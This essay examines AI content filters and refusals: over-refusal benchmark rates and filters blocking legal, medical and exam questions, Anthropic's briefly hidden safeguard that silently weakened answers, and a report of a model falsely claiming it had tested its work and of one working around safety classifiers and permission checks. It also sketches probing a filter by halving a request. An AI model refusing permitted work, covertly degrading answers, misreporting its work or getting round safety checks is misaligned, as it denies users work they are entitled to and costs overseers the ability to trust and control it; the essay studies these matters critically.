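People without a lawyer also need help putting an account into the right form. In *Why is Copilot being limited?*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Walters (2026) complained that the Copilot assistant would not help people who represent themselves prepare civil-rights complaints. Walters accepted that the software should not give legal advice, but objected that it also refused to organise a complaint, check it for the required sections or make the language clearer and more neutral. Courts hold people without lawyers to technical standards too, and Walters argued that lawyers often turn down civil-rights cases against government bodies even when offered payment.

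An AI system on the forum answered 19 seconds later. Its answer is not an official Microsoft statement, but it gives the usual reasons for caution: legal documents can affect a person's rights, language models make mistakes, and users may treat the software as a substitute for a lawyer. It also said that Copilot could still help with editing and organisation, but that the filters might block legal material even when the request was only about procedure, which was almost exactly Walters's complaint. A human moderator replied the next day that forum staff could not change the product, and recommended the feedback button.

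The case for caution is strong when someone asks whether they have a claim or how long they have to file it, because a person without a lawyer is poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. The case is weaker for headings and grammar, where the user can compare the result with the court's published template. These requests can be hard to separate, because deciding which facts belong under which claim is partly a legal judgement. Walters also didn't quote the requests that failed, and some may have been closer to legal strategy than the complaint suggests.

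Medical software runs into the same difficulty. The glucose app's developer listed terms from the failing prompts, including "progesterone", "luteal phase" and "diabetes". Two features with differently built prompts failed, which suggests that the subject caused the failures rather than a particular phrase. A supplier has good reason to stop a phone's language model from advising a diabetic on insulin, but the developer says the app gave no medical advice.

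In each of these cases, the software reacted to the subject of the text, although the risk lay in what the user wanted done with it. Subjects are easier to detect, which is probably why suppliers rely on them. Microsoft acknowledges the problem by offering an optional exemption for legal review and police work, but it is for organisations with an administrator, so a litigant working alone is unlikely to benefit.

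GitHub lets Copilot work on some sensitive subjects and asks customers to review the output. Its guidance names finance, healthcare and housing as areas that need particular care. Copilot's inline suggestions change nothing until the programmer accepts them. This is a safeguard, but GitHub warns that people come to accept AI output too readily, and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong answer. A refusal avoids that mistake, but it also pushes the user towards another tool, whose answers may be no better.

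GitHub is also more relaxed about offensive words when Copilot summarises a proposed change to a program. It lists the repetition of such words as one of the feature's limitations, and tells users to expect terms from their own work in the summary.

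## Should a filter tell the user that it has acted?

Most of the writers and programmers whose tools refused their text could see that something had gone wrong. But in June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to weaken its answers on certain subjects without notifying the user.

The plan lasted less than two days. It is still the most useful case for judging silent filters because Anthropic described the safeguard in writing, gave its reasons and then publicly reversed its decision.

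### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June with a system card, a document that sets out a model's abilities, test results and safeguards. On page 13 of the 319-page card, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its examples were building pretraining pipelines (software that feeds data to a model in the first stage of training), building systems that spread training across many computers, and designing AI chips. Anthropic has since rewritten the passage, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original.

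Fable 5's other new safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. When one of these acted in Claude's apps, the user saw a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. On AI development, Fable 5 itself would keep answering in a weakened form. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt before the model processed it; adding a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction; or using *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of extra or selected values.

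Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described the hidden safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, but Anthropic had written that the safeguard did not switch models. A user can discover a switch by checking which model answered, but that check would not have revealed this safeguard because the model's name would have been correct.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, so its effects may not be rare within them. If those organisations sent an average number of requests, the safeguard would have weakened about a third of their answers. They probably sent more, which would lower that share.

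Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. It added a technical safeguard because it thought the terms would not stop the people most willing to break them. It also worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections, although it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) that it was uncertain how severe this risk was. After the criticism began, Anthropic also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that, for national-security reasons, it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their AI chips.

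Criticism came within hours, some of it from people who usually side with Anthropic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called the policy "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's own work on an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hold back AI work in cancer and Alzheimer's research.

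Late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI, Anthropic announced that it would replace the hidden safeguard with a visible one, and apologised for getting the balance wrong. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests in biology and cybersecurity already did, and programs that used the model directly would receive a refusal with a reason. In the revised card, dated 11 June, Anthropic dropped the 0.03 per cent estimate and wrote that the new classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

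The revised card also reports that early prototypes of the hidden version made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, in a way that Anthropic's staff described as apparent distress. Anthropic reported that the version it launched caused no more signs of distress than the unmodified model showed.

### The case for acting silently

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its choice. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A company can aim an invisible one more narrowly and launch it quickly "with very few false positives".

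Probing is easy when every block produces a notice. Suppose a forbidden request has 16 sentences and only one of them triggers the filter. The sender submits half of the sentences, checks for a notice, and keeps halving. After four attempts the sender knows which sentence to rewrite. To stop this, the supplier has to block the likely rewrites and the harmless requests that resemble them, which is one reason for a wide safety margin. If the supplier hides the block, the sender only gets answers that seem somewhat better or worse and has to guess why.

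In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a long review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) argues more fully than Anthropic did that a visible downgrade gives attackers an "oracle" on what the classifier catches. He also argues that, judged only by the answers people receive, hidden weakening was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, because so few people would ever have encountered it. He still thinks the decision was a serious mistake.

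The argument has a weakness that Mowshowitz doesn't discuss. Anthropic said that its main targets were foreign adversaries, presumably including companies that train advanced models. Such a company can run the code it receives, measure the training speed and compare the result with another model's work. It would also have known to check, since Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard. A student with one computer would have been much easier to fool.

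Suppliers can also discourage probing without hiding anything. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those about AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. OpenAI considers an account's recent history, so someone who sends many suspicious requests can face extra checks on later ones. Both methods can also penalise legitimate researchers who often trigger the filter, but the researchers at least know about it.

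Anthropic warned in June that the visible version might cause more false positives while it refined the classifiers. By September it listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, though it gave no figure. This suggests that a supplier can make a visible filter reasonably precise within a few months. But it doesn't show that Anthropic could have done so by 9 June, and half of Anthropic's argument was about speed.

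This problem is easier for email services because the sender and the recipient are different people. Microsoft can hide a block from a spammer and still let the recipient's administrator see the message in quarantine. With an AI model, the person Anthropic suspects is also the customer it owes an explanation.

### Which objections a notice answers

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is "categorically misaligned". He could no longer trust the best available model for work in his own field.

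A user could not have restored that trust by testing. At Anthropic's estimated rate, someone who sent 1,000 ordinary requests would have had about a 26 per cent chance of triggering the safeguard at least once. They would then have had to distinguish the one weakened answer from the model's ordinary mistakes. Researchers who asked only about AI development would have triggered it more often, but they still could not have told a deliberate error from an accidental one.

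The suspicion would also have spread to people the safeguard never affected. Mowshowitz thinks a hidden filter that acts on 0.03 per cent of queries does more damage than a visible one that acts ten times as often, because under the hidden one anybody who gets an odd answer about machine learning may suspect sabotage. Developers already had some reason to be suspicious, because earlier in 2026 Anthropic had made unannounced changes to its coding tool, Claude Code, that they said made it worse.

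Mowshowitz also points out that every AI company suppresses some kinds of answer through training, often without the user noticing. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a trained behavior is part of the product that everyone receives, and reviewers can find and describe it. Anthropic's safeguard would have given one user the normal model and another a weakened one under the same name.

A visible fallback removes most of this problem, because the user knows which answers to doubt. This only works if the user believes that no other hidden safeguard exists, and Lambert wrote on 11 June that the change didn't fully repair the broken trust. But Anthropic had itself disclosed the hidden safeguard in a public document before anyone caught it, so it probably wasn't trying to deceive its customers. The fault was that the disclosure was on page 13 of a technical document, and customers who hadn't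 read it would not have known.

Understanding AI reported that critics worried the restrictions would stop academic researchers from measuring the model properly. An outside group testing how much Fable 5 could help with AI research would have measured the weakened version and published the result as the model's real ability. If the group was studying the model's dangers, the error would have made the model look safer than it was.

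When a fallback is visible, a tester can mark the answers it affected. Anthropic, for example, told readers that Fable 5's scores include the effects of its safeguards and of the fallback to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3, while Mythos 5, the same model without these safeguards, scored 88.0. Outsiders still need special access to measure the full model on blocked subjects, but they know which results they are missing.

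A notice does not address the commercial objection. The rule limits the work of Anthropic's competitors, while Anthropic can still use its strongest model to build the next one. Anthropic announced the safeguard about a week after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Jeremy Howard, founder of the research group Fast AI, argued that a company worried about the pace of AI should do the reverse and stop using the leading model for its own frontier research. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

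Anthropic's concern about less careful competitors may be sincere, and many companies forbid customers from using a product to build a rival one. Mowshowitz considers this a legitimate reason in itself. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rule comes from safety and how much from competition, since both motives lead to the same filter. If the filter tells customers when it has acted, they can at least see how often the rule affects them and take that work to another supplier.

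### Model switches at OpenAI

OpenAI had a similar dispute nine months earlier. On 2 September 2025 it announced that ChatGPT would send conversations showing "acute distress" to a model better suited to them. On 27 September, users who examined the data behind their conversations found that a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented, was answering some of their messages.

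Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded the next day in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He wrote that OpenAI was testing a safety router that acted on single messages when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond the acute distress OpenAI had first described. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater".

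OpenAI had a serious reason for the router. Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, linked it to cases in which ChatGPT validated users' delusions, and to a lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with it. OpenAI meant the switch to give a person at risk a better answer, unlike Anthropic's hidden safeguard, which was meant to make answers worse. There is also a case for not announcing the switch, because someone who has just described feeling desperate may not want a banner about a safety system.

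The case for not telling the user depends on the router acting mostly on people in distress, and the available evidence suggests that it doesn't. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges by a user who called the assistant "Nexus". When the user asked it to "distil" its last reply, the model the user had chosen answered. When the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus" and made the same request, the safety model answered instead. Both messages asked the assistant to transform existing text, and neither contained any sign of distress.

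This is one user's data, and Lex had another AI model do the analysis. The two messages also came at different points in a conversation, so something earlier could have affected the result. The exchanges show that the router sometimes acted on a cheerful message, but not how often it made such choices across ChatGPT. They also show that a user could learn this only by asking the assistant or inspecting the data, which the user would have to suspect something to do.

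In February 2026 a programmer had to investigate in this way with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user reported choosing the GPT-5.3-Codex model and working with it since the morning. In the afternoon it became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the response listed the model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The log recorded the request as completed, with no error.

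The log doesn't include a reason for the switch, but the user suspected OpenAI's new cybersecurity checks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model for which OpenAI activated its stricter cyber safeguards, a precaution it took without definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant level of ability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex*. A bug was also causing OpenAI's system to flag some users wrongly around this time. The user had already verified their identity for security work but reported that the switching came back.

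OpenAI's notices had become clearer by the middle of 2026, when GPT-5.6 was its newest model. According to OpenAI, Codex displays a message when a request needs extra safety checks, and can let the user choose to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. If the answer fails the check, Codex displays "This content can't be shown". OpenAI promises that Codex will not silently switch models "through this control", which does not rule out silent switches by other means.

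If an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily apply extra checks to every request from that account, including those on unrelated subjects. It planned to share these account flags between Codex and ChatGPT, so a security researcher's work in one could slow an ordinary question in the other. OpenAI explains this on its help page, but users can't tell from the on-screen message whether the request or the account triggered the check.

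OpenAI sends an explicit error to programs that use its models directly. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives the code "cyber_policy", which a program can receive when OpenAI temporarily withdraws access or, for some customers, when it blocks a single request. The error can arrive partway through an answer, which may annoy a developer, but a response from a different model would be much easier to mistake for the expected result.

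### When a program receives the answer

People who read an answer themselves may notice that it is thin or slow, as the Codex user did. A script extracts what it needs from whatever text comes back and passes the result to the next step without detecting either problem.

In an invented example, a hospital group has 300 incident reports about three models of infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs into a vein. A script sends each report to a language model, which gives a short reason and then answers yes or no on whether the pump harmed a patient. A second script counts the yes answers for each pump model, and the group withdraws any with ten or more. A language model then writes a memo about the results for the safety committee.

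Pump B harmed patients in 12 of the reports, so the group should withdraw it. Five of those 12 describe morphine overdoses in detail, and a filter acts on them. The table shows what happens if the developer never planned for this.

| What comes back for the five reports | What the script records | Count for pump B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answers | Five yes answers | 12 | Withdrawn |
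| No text | Nothing to count | 7 | Stays in use |
| Answers that stop during the explanation | No verdict to count | 7 | Stays in use |
| Answers from a weaker model, which misses the harm in three reports | Two yes answers and three no answers | 9 | Stays in use |

The filter affected fewer than 2 per cent of the reports, yet it removed up to 42 per cent of the evidence against pump B. Filters react to subjects, and serious reports are the most likely to contain alarming ones. If the same number of reports had failed at random, the count for pump B would most likely have stayed at 12.

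The memo makes matters worse because the committee reads a confident statement that no pump reached the threshold and does not see the five reports. If a purchasing department then uses the memo to order more of pump B, the mistake is two steps removed from anyone who could recognise it.

The developer could prevent this if the supplier gave notice. The script can use the refusal marker in Claude's response to record the five reports as unread. That puts the true count for pump B between 7 and 12, a range that includes the threshold, so the script should send those five reports to a nurse before anyone makes a decision. The same method works with a visible fallback, because the response names the model that answered and the script can treat that model's verdicts as provisional.

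If the filter secretly weakens answers, the script still receives 300 complete answers under the right model name. The developer could add test reports with known answers, but these would reveal the problem only if they resembled the reports that trigger the filter, and the developer doesn't know which those are. The only reliable remedy left is for a person to read all 300 reports, which is the work the group wanted to avoid.

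A notice can also fail to reach a person. A script that keeps only the text of each response will discard the marker before the memo is written.

Agents complicate this further, because a model now decides how to handle the missing result and how to describe it. During its own use of Mythos 5, Anthropic recorded a case in which the model claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. An agent that did the same might report all 300 incident reports as processed. Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5.1, was less likely to claim falsely that it had completed a task. But that model's *System Card* (2026) describes rare cases in which it worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. An agent that receives a clear refusal may therefore reword the request and try again, as a human attacker would, without telling the user.

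The hospital group can guard against both problems by having ordinary code, rather than the agent, keep the list of blocked and substituted answers. If the code attaches that list to the memo, the committee will see that someone still needs to read five reports about pump B.

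## How often do filters block legitimate material?

The hospital example assumed that a filter would act on five of 300 reports. Suppliers publish few real error rates, and the figures they do publish measure different things. Even a known rate is easy to misread, because its effect depends on how rare the forbidden material is and how many items the filter checks.

### When forbidden material is rare

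Suppose a storage company scans a billion files, of which 1,000, or one in a million, are forbidden. A filter that catches 90 per cent of the forbidden files flags 900 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent files, a share called the *false positive rate*, it flags about a million innocent files. More than 99.9 per cent of the files it flags are therefore innocent.

At a false positive rate of one in a million, the filter flags the same 900 forbidden files and about 1,000 innocent ones, so slightly more than half of its flags are still wrong. As a rule of thumb, a filter that catches most forbidden material is wrong about half the time it flags a file if its false positive rate equals the share of files that are forbidden. The worse filter would also be wrong about half the time if one file in 1,000 were forbidden, because it would flag 900,000 forbidden files and 999,000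 innocent ones.

Human review works much better with a precise filter than with an imprecise one. If reviewers wrongly confirm one in 100 of the innocent files they see, they will confirm about 10,000 innocent files at the first error rate and about ten at the second. The real numbers would probably be higher, because a photograph that looks like abuse to a classifier may also look like abuse to a reviewer, as happened with the father's pictures for a doctor.

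### Small rates over a long job

A filter that rarely acts on a single request can still cause problems over a long job. If it acts on a share p of requests, the chance that it acts at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At the 0.03 per cent that Anthropic estimated for its hidden safeguard, that chance is 3 per cent for 100 requests, 26 per cent for 1,000 and 95 per cent for 10,000. An agent can easily send thousands of requests, and one refusal may stop it.

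The formula assumes that requests are independent, which is rarely true. Requests in one job tend to share a subject, and a flagged passage can stay in the conversation and trigger the filter again, so blocks come in clusters. The 26 per cent figure overstates the risk for a company that summarises invoices and understates it for one whose work is close to a forbidden subject.

### Four figures for Claude Fable 5

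*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports an outsider's test of Fable 5's filter in June 2026. The tester took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and sent each one separately to Fable 5 and to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43, or 36 per cent.

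The filter blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine, but none of the 60 in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to restore its phosphocreatine after hard exercise.

Each subject had only 15 questions, so the individual rates are rough, although 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely unless the true rate was above about 80 per cent. The overall rate of 36 per cent mostly reflects the tester's choice of subjects, since a test of only biology questions would have given 100 per cent and one of only mathematics questions would have given zero. The tester also warned that Anthropic can adjust the filter at any time without changing the model.

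These were false positives because the questions were legitimate, but the cause was the launch's deliberately broad biology filter, not a classifier error about giraffes.

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives a much lower figure, with filters triggering in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This is not a false positive rate, because it counts every session in which a filter acted, rightly or wrongly. A session can also contain any number of requests. If each session had 20 independent requests, 5 per cent of sessions would correspond to about one request in 390.

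Both figures can be right, because a filter can block every biology question and still act in few sessions if few people use the model for biology. Neither figure would help a biology teacher and a maths teacher at the same school, since the filter would block the biology teacher constantly and the maths teacher almost never.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an 85 per cent cut in biology fallbacks, but it did not give the starting level, so readers can't tell how many remain. Anthropic expected the improvement mainly in everyday health and educational questions, such as interpreting lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so the update probably helped students much more than drug developers.

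| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Harmless exam questions blocked | 120 questions, half of them in biology, chemistry or medicine |
| Under 5% | Sessions in which a filter acted, rightly or wrongly | All sessions in Anthropic's early data |
| 0.03% | Requests the hidden safeguard would have affected | All traffic, by Anthropic's estimate |
| About 85% | Fall in biology fallbacks | Biology fallbacks before the August update |

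*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how the filters affected independent tests of Fable 5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's score fell from 93.18 per cent to 55.56 per cent, and its rank from second to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it answered itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6 per cent of those the filters sent to it, and the combined score was 22.0 per cent. If the combined score is a simple weighted average, the filters diverted about 15 per cent of the tasks, three times Anthropic's upper figure for sessions. Both figures can be right, because exams for AI models contain far more advanced science than ordinary use does.

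### Benchmarks of unnecessary refusal

Researchers measure how often models refuse without good reason by using collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of persuasion, Jordan needed many refusals and so tested six models on ten such collections and related ones. Each model received each of 7,664 prompts once in August 2026. Two models from other suppliers judged every reply, and Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if both agreed.

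The table gives results for three of the collections. XSTest (2023) and FalseReject (2025) contain harmless prompts, while HarmBench contains harmful requests. The figures for Opus 5 include requests that Anthropic's filter stopped before the model could finish an answer. The table omits such blocks for the other models, which had few or none.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
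|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6% | 28.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 98.4% |

Models refuse very few of the harmless prompts in XSTest, but the same models refused between about a seventh and almost half of those in FalseReject. Refusal rates on EVOREFUSE, another collection from 2025, fell in between, from 2.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 12.3 per cent for Opus 5. Suppliers have had years to correct the mistakes that XSTest exposes, and the newer prompts are harder because they were designed to trigger refusals. For the same reason, the FalseReject rates are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

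Apart from GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that stopped more harmful requests generally refused more harmless ones too. Haiku 4.5 stopped 16 more of every 100 harmful requests than Gemini 3 Flash, and refused 30 more of every 100 harmless ones. However, Opus 5 and GPT-5 mini stopped almost the same share of harmful requests, and Opus 5 refused eight fewer of every 100 harmless ones.

Jordan also separated blocks by the supplier's filter from refusals that the model wrote itself, which most benchmarks combine. Across the whole collection, Anthropic's filter blocked 794 prompts to Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. Of the 794 prompts that the filter blocked, 517 were ones that the collections label harmless, about 9 per cent of all such prompts. On one of the harmless collections, OR-Bench-Hard, the filter caused nearly three-quarters of the apparent refusals that would otherwise look like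 excessive caution by the model. A customer who complains about refusals may therefore need a change to the filter rather than a retrained model.

Resending a refused prompt rarely gets an answer. Jordan sent most of the refused prompts four more times, leaving out the harmful collections. Among the refusals with clear results, the share that produced a mixture of answers and refusals was about 10 per cent for Opus 5, 2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures are sensitive to how one counts replies on which the judges disagreed.

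Customers who count refusals in their own logs by searching for phrases such as "I can't help" will probably get the wrong total. This method overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, giving 32.8 per cent when the judges found 20.9 per cent, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. Opus 5 words its refusals conversationally, so the search understated its rate, giving 7.0 per cent when the judges found 11.5 per cent.

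### Tests on real documents

These collections consist mostly of standalone questions and requests, so they reveal little about transformation tasks. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) did test work on existing documents in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They split the facts of 200 criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court into 1,652 paragraphs and asked four small models to extract the key information from each one. They ran the test in English, French and German. A court might well use models like these, because they run on its own computers and keep case files confidential.

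Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5 per cent of the paragraphs in any language. Apertus, a Swiss model, refused about 1 per cent. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8 per cent in English, 12.5 per cent in French and 25.6 per cent in German. The models ran without a separate filter, so these refusals came from their training alone.

Judgments in the study had about eight paragraphs each. If Llama's refusals in English were independent of one another, about four in five judgments would have lost at least one paragraph. Refusals probably cluster in the most violent cases, so the real share is likely lower, but a missing paragraph could also matter most in those cases.

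Kucherenko and colleagues then added a sentence, adapted from a prompt that a real court uses, in which the user claimed to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. Llama's refusal rate in English rose from 18.8 to 69.0 per cent, and Apertus's in French rose from 1.1 to 19.3 per cent. Gemma and Qwen hardly changed. Guides to AI tools often advise users to state their profession, but a lawyer who did so with Llama would have made it much less useful. The researchers don't know the cause, though they point to a similar result for cybersecurity professionals who explained that they had permission.

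Benchmark scores predicted these results poorly. In the same study, Gemma refused an average of about 6 per cent of harmless benchmark questions in French, but only 0.4 per cent of the French court paragraphs. In German, Llama refused about 16 per cent of the questions but 25.6 per cent of the court paragraphs. An organisation therefore has to test a model on its own documents to know how the model will handle them.

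Even this test can miss cases where a model avoids a task. The researchers looked for refusals using a list of phrases and a second model as judge, but they note that a model can avoid a task without refusing, by producing something irrelevant. Partial omissions would be even harder to count.

### How many reports are useful to the police

For image scanning, the best public evidence comes from the police who receive the reports. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, gets them from NCMEC, the US clearing house. According to BMI, BKA and UBSKM (2025), a joint statement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse, there were 205,728 reports in 2024, of which 106,353, or 52 per cent, were criminally relevant under German law. The year before, 89,336 reports were relevant, according to a paper published by the German parliament (Bundestag, 2025).

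The share had barely changed by mid-2026, when the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from the United States. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) quotes Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of parliament, who called almost half of these reports "Falschmeldungen" (false reports).

The figures do not fully support that conclusion. A company can correctly identify an image that breaks US law or its own rules but is legal in Germany. German law exempts some sexual images that adolescents make by consent for their own use. Other reports may contain too little information to establish a crime. In either case, the police have no offence to pursue, but the filter may have recognised the image correctly.

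The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published police data in 2022 on 4,192 reports that Ireland had received from NCMEC in 2020. The police confirmed abuse material in 852 of them (20 per cent) and classed 471 (11 per cent) as false positives. Counting every unconfirmed report as a filter error would put the error rate at 80 per cent instead of 11. The true rate could still be above 11 per cent, because most of the reports were in neither group.

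The police figures can also understate the filters' mistakes. Company reviewers discard some wrong flags before anyone sends a report, and some users lose their accounts without appearing in police statistics. Some reports also come from users and staff rather than automated scans.

Police statistics give the share of reports that were useful, while a false positive rate is the share of innocent files that a filter flags. If companies had scanned 100 billion German files in 2024 (an invented figure) and all 99,375 reports without criminal relevance had been filter errors, the false positive rate would have been about one in a million. As in the example of the billion files, a filter with a very low false positive rate could still be wrong in about half of its reports.

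Vogtschmidt objected that the reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. A teenager loses that privacy when a police officer sees their legal picture, whether or not the software made a mistake.

EU-wide figures are weaker than the German ones. The first exemption for scanning required companies to report their error rates, but in 2023 the European Commission found the data insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate.

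Errors can also start with the police. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. One appears to have been a documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. The BKA had evidently not checked the videos, and admitted the mistake only after the journalist asked.

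### What the filters catch

The 106,353 relevant reports are a substantial benefit. Holger Münch, the BKA's president, said that the agency passed cases to state authorities 16,000 times and that 75 per cent of leads currently resulted in a suspect being identified, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. Several reports can concern one person, which may explain much of the gap between the two totals. But Münch's officers were already overwhelmed, and every irrelevant report takes time from one that might lead them to a child.

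For AI models, the evidence comes mainly from tests. Anthropic reported at launch that its filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. An outside partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even with any of 30 publicly known jailbreaks added. A programme that pays people for finding flaws produced no universal jailbreak, a method that removes the safeguards altogether, in more than 1,000 hours of testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one. These results show that the filters can stop a capable attacker, but they don't measure how many real attackers the filters have stopped.

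### What a threshold should depend on

The right threshold for a filter depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability that an item is harmful, H the harm that blocking it would prevent, and C the harm done by blocking a legitimate item. Blocking does more good than harm when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means p is greater than C / (C + H). If missing a harmful item is 99 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, the filter should block anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 of the items blocked just above that threshold will be legitimate, even though the threshold is set correctly.

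This is the best argument for a wide safety margin in biology, where H could be enormous and may justify blocking even a great many exam questions. But H is only the harm that the block prevents. Someone who can get the same help from another model or a textbook loses nothing when the filter blocks them, and for the giraffe question H is effectively zero.

Suppliers can also lower C by sending flagged tasks to an older model instead of refusing them. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was about five percentage points lower for tasks sent to the older model, although the two groups of tasks were not identical. That loss is much smaller than the loss from a refusal, so a filter with a fallback can reasonably have a lower threshold than one that returns nothing.

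A false positive does far more harm when it closes an account than when it sends a file to a person for review. The same classifier score could justify the review but fall far short of justifying the closure. A company that applies one threshold to both actions will either review too little or close too many accounts.

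## Can customers and outsiders check what a filter did?

To judge whether a supplier has set a threshold well, a customer has to know whether a filter acted, which rule it applied and whether it was right. Software often shows customers one of these things without the others. *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer's post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a French chatbot instructed to ask new users whether they preferred formal or informal address. Azure's filter blocked the text and labelled it "Sexual (medium)", so the developer knew that a filter had acted and which category it had applied, but the label was plainly wrong. Microsoft trained and tested its classifiers on French, so unfamiliarity with the language doesn't explain the mistake.

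### What Microsoft 365 records

Microsoft adds an entry to its audit log whenever someone uses Copilot, and administrators can search the log in Purview, its compliance software. According to Microsoft, each entry lists the user, the time, the program and the files Copilot accessed. It identifies the prompt and response by number but doesn't include their text.

One sample entry in Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* records someone using Copilot in Word on a document called AboutElephants.docx. It lists the document and two messages, a prompt and a response. If Copilot had refused to work on the document, the entry could have been identical.

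Some filter actions have their own fields. If a policy stops Copilot from opening a file, the entry can name the policy and its rules. Other fields mark a suspected jailbreak in the prompt or hidden instructions in a file. But Microsoft's list of common fields has none for blocks by the violence or sexual content filters, or for refusals by the model itself. An administrator can therefore see that a company rule stopped Copilot from opening a salary file, but not that Copilot declined to summarise a witness statement.

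The remaining option is to read the conversation. Purview can display the text of prompts and responses, and Microsoft 365 keeps copies in the user's mailbox. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports finding part of a response in these copies encoded in Base64, which software can easily decode but people can't read directly. An administrator could search the text for phrases such as "I can't help", but that method miscounts refusals. Employees may also have good reason to object to an administrator reading their conversations, for example if they had asked Copilot to tidy up a complaint about a manager.

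Microsoft keeps much better records of the rules that customers write themselves to protect sensitive data. The *Office 365 Management Activity API schema* lists one event for a rule match and another for a match that no longer applies. The second event can include the reason, which may be that the document changed, the policy changed or somebody overrode the rule, and it has a field for a justification. An override is the closest these logs come to showing whether the filter was right, because it means that a person disagreed.

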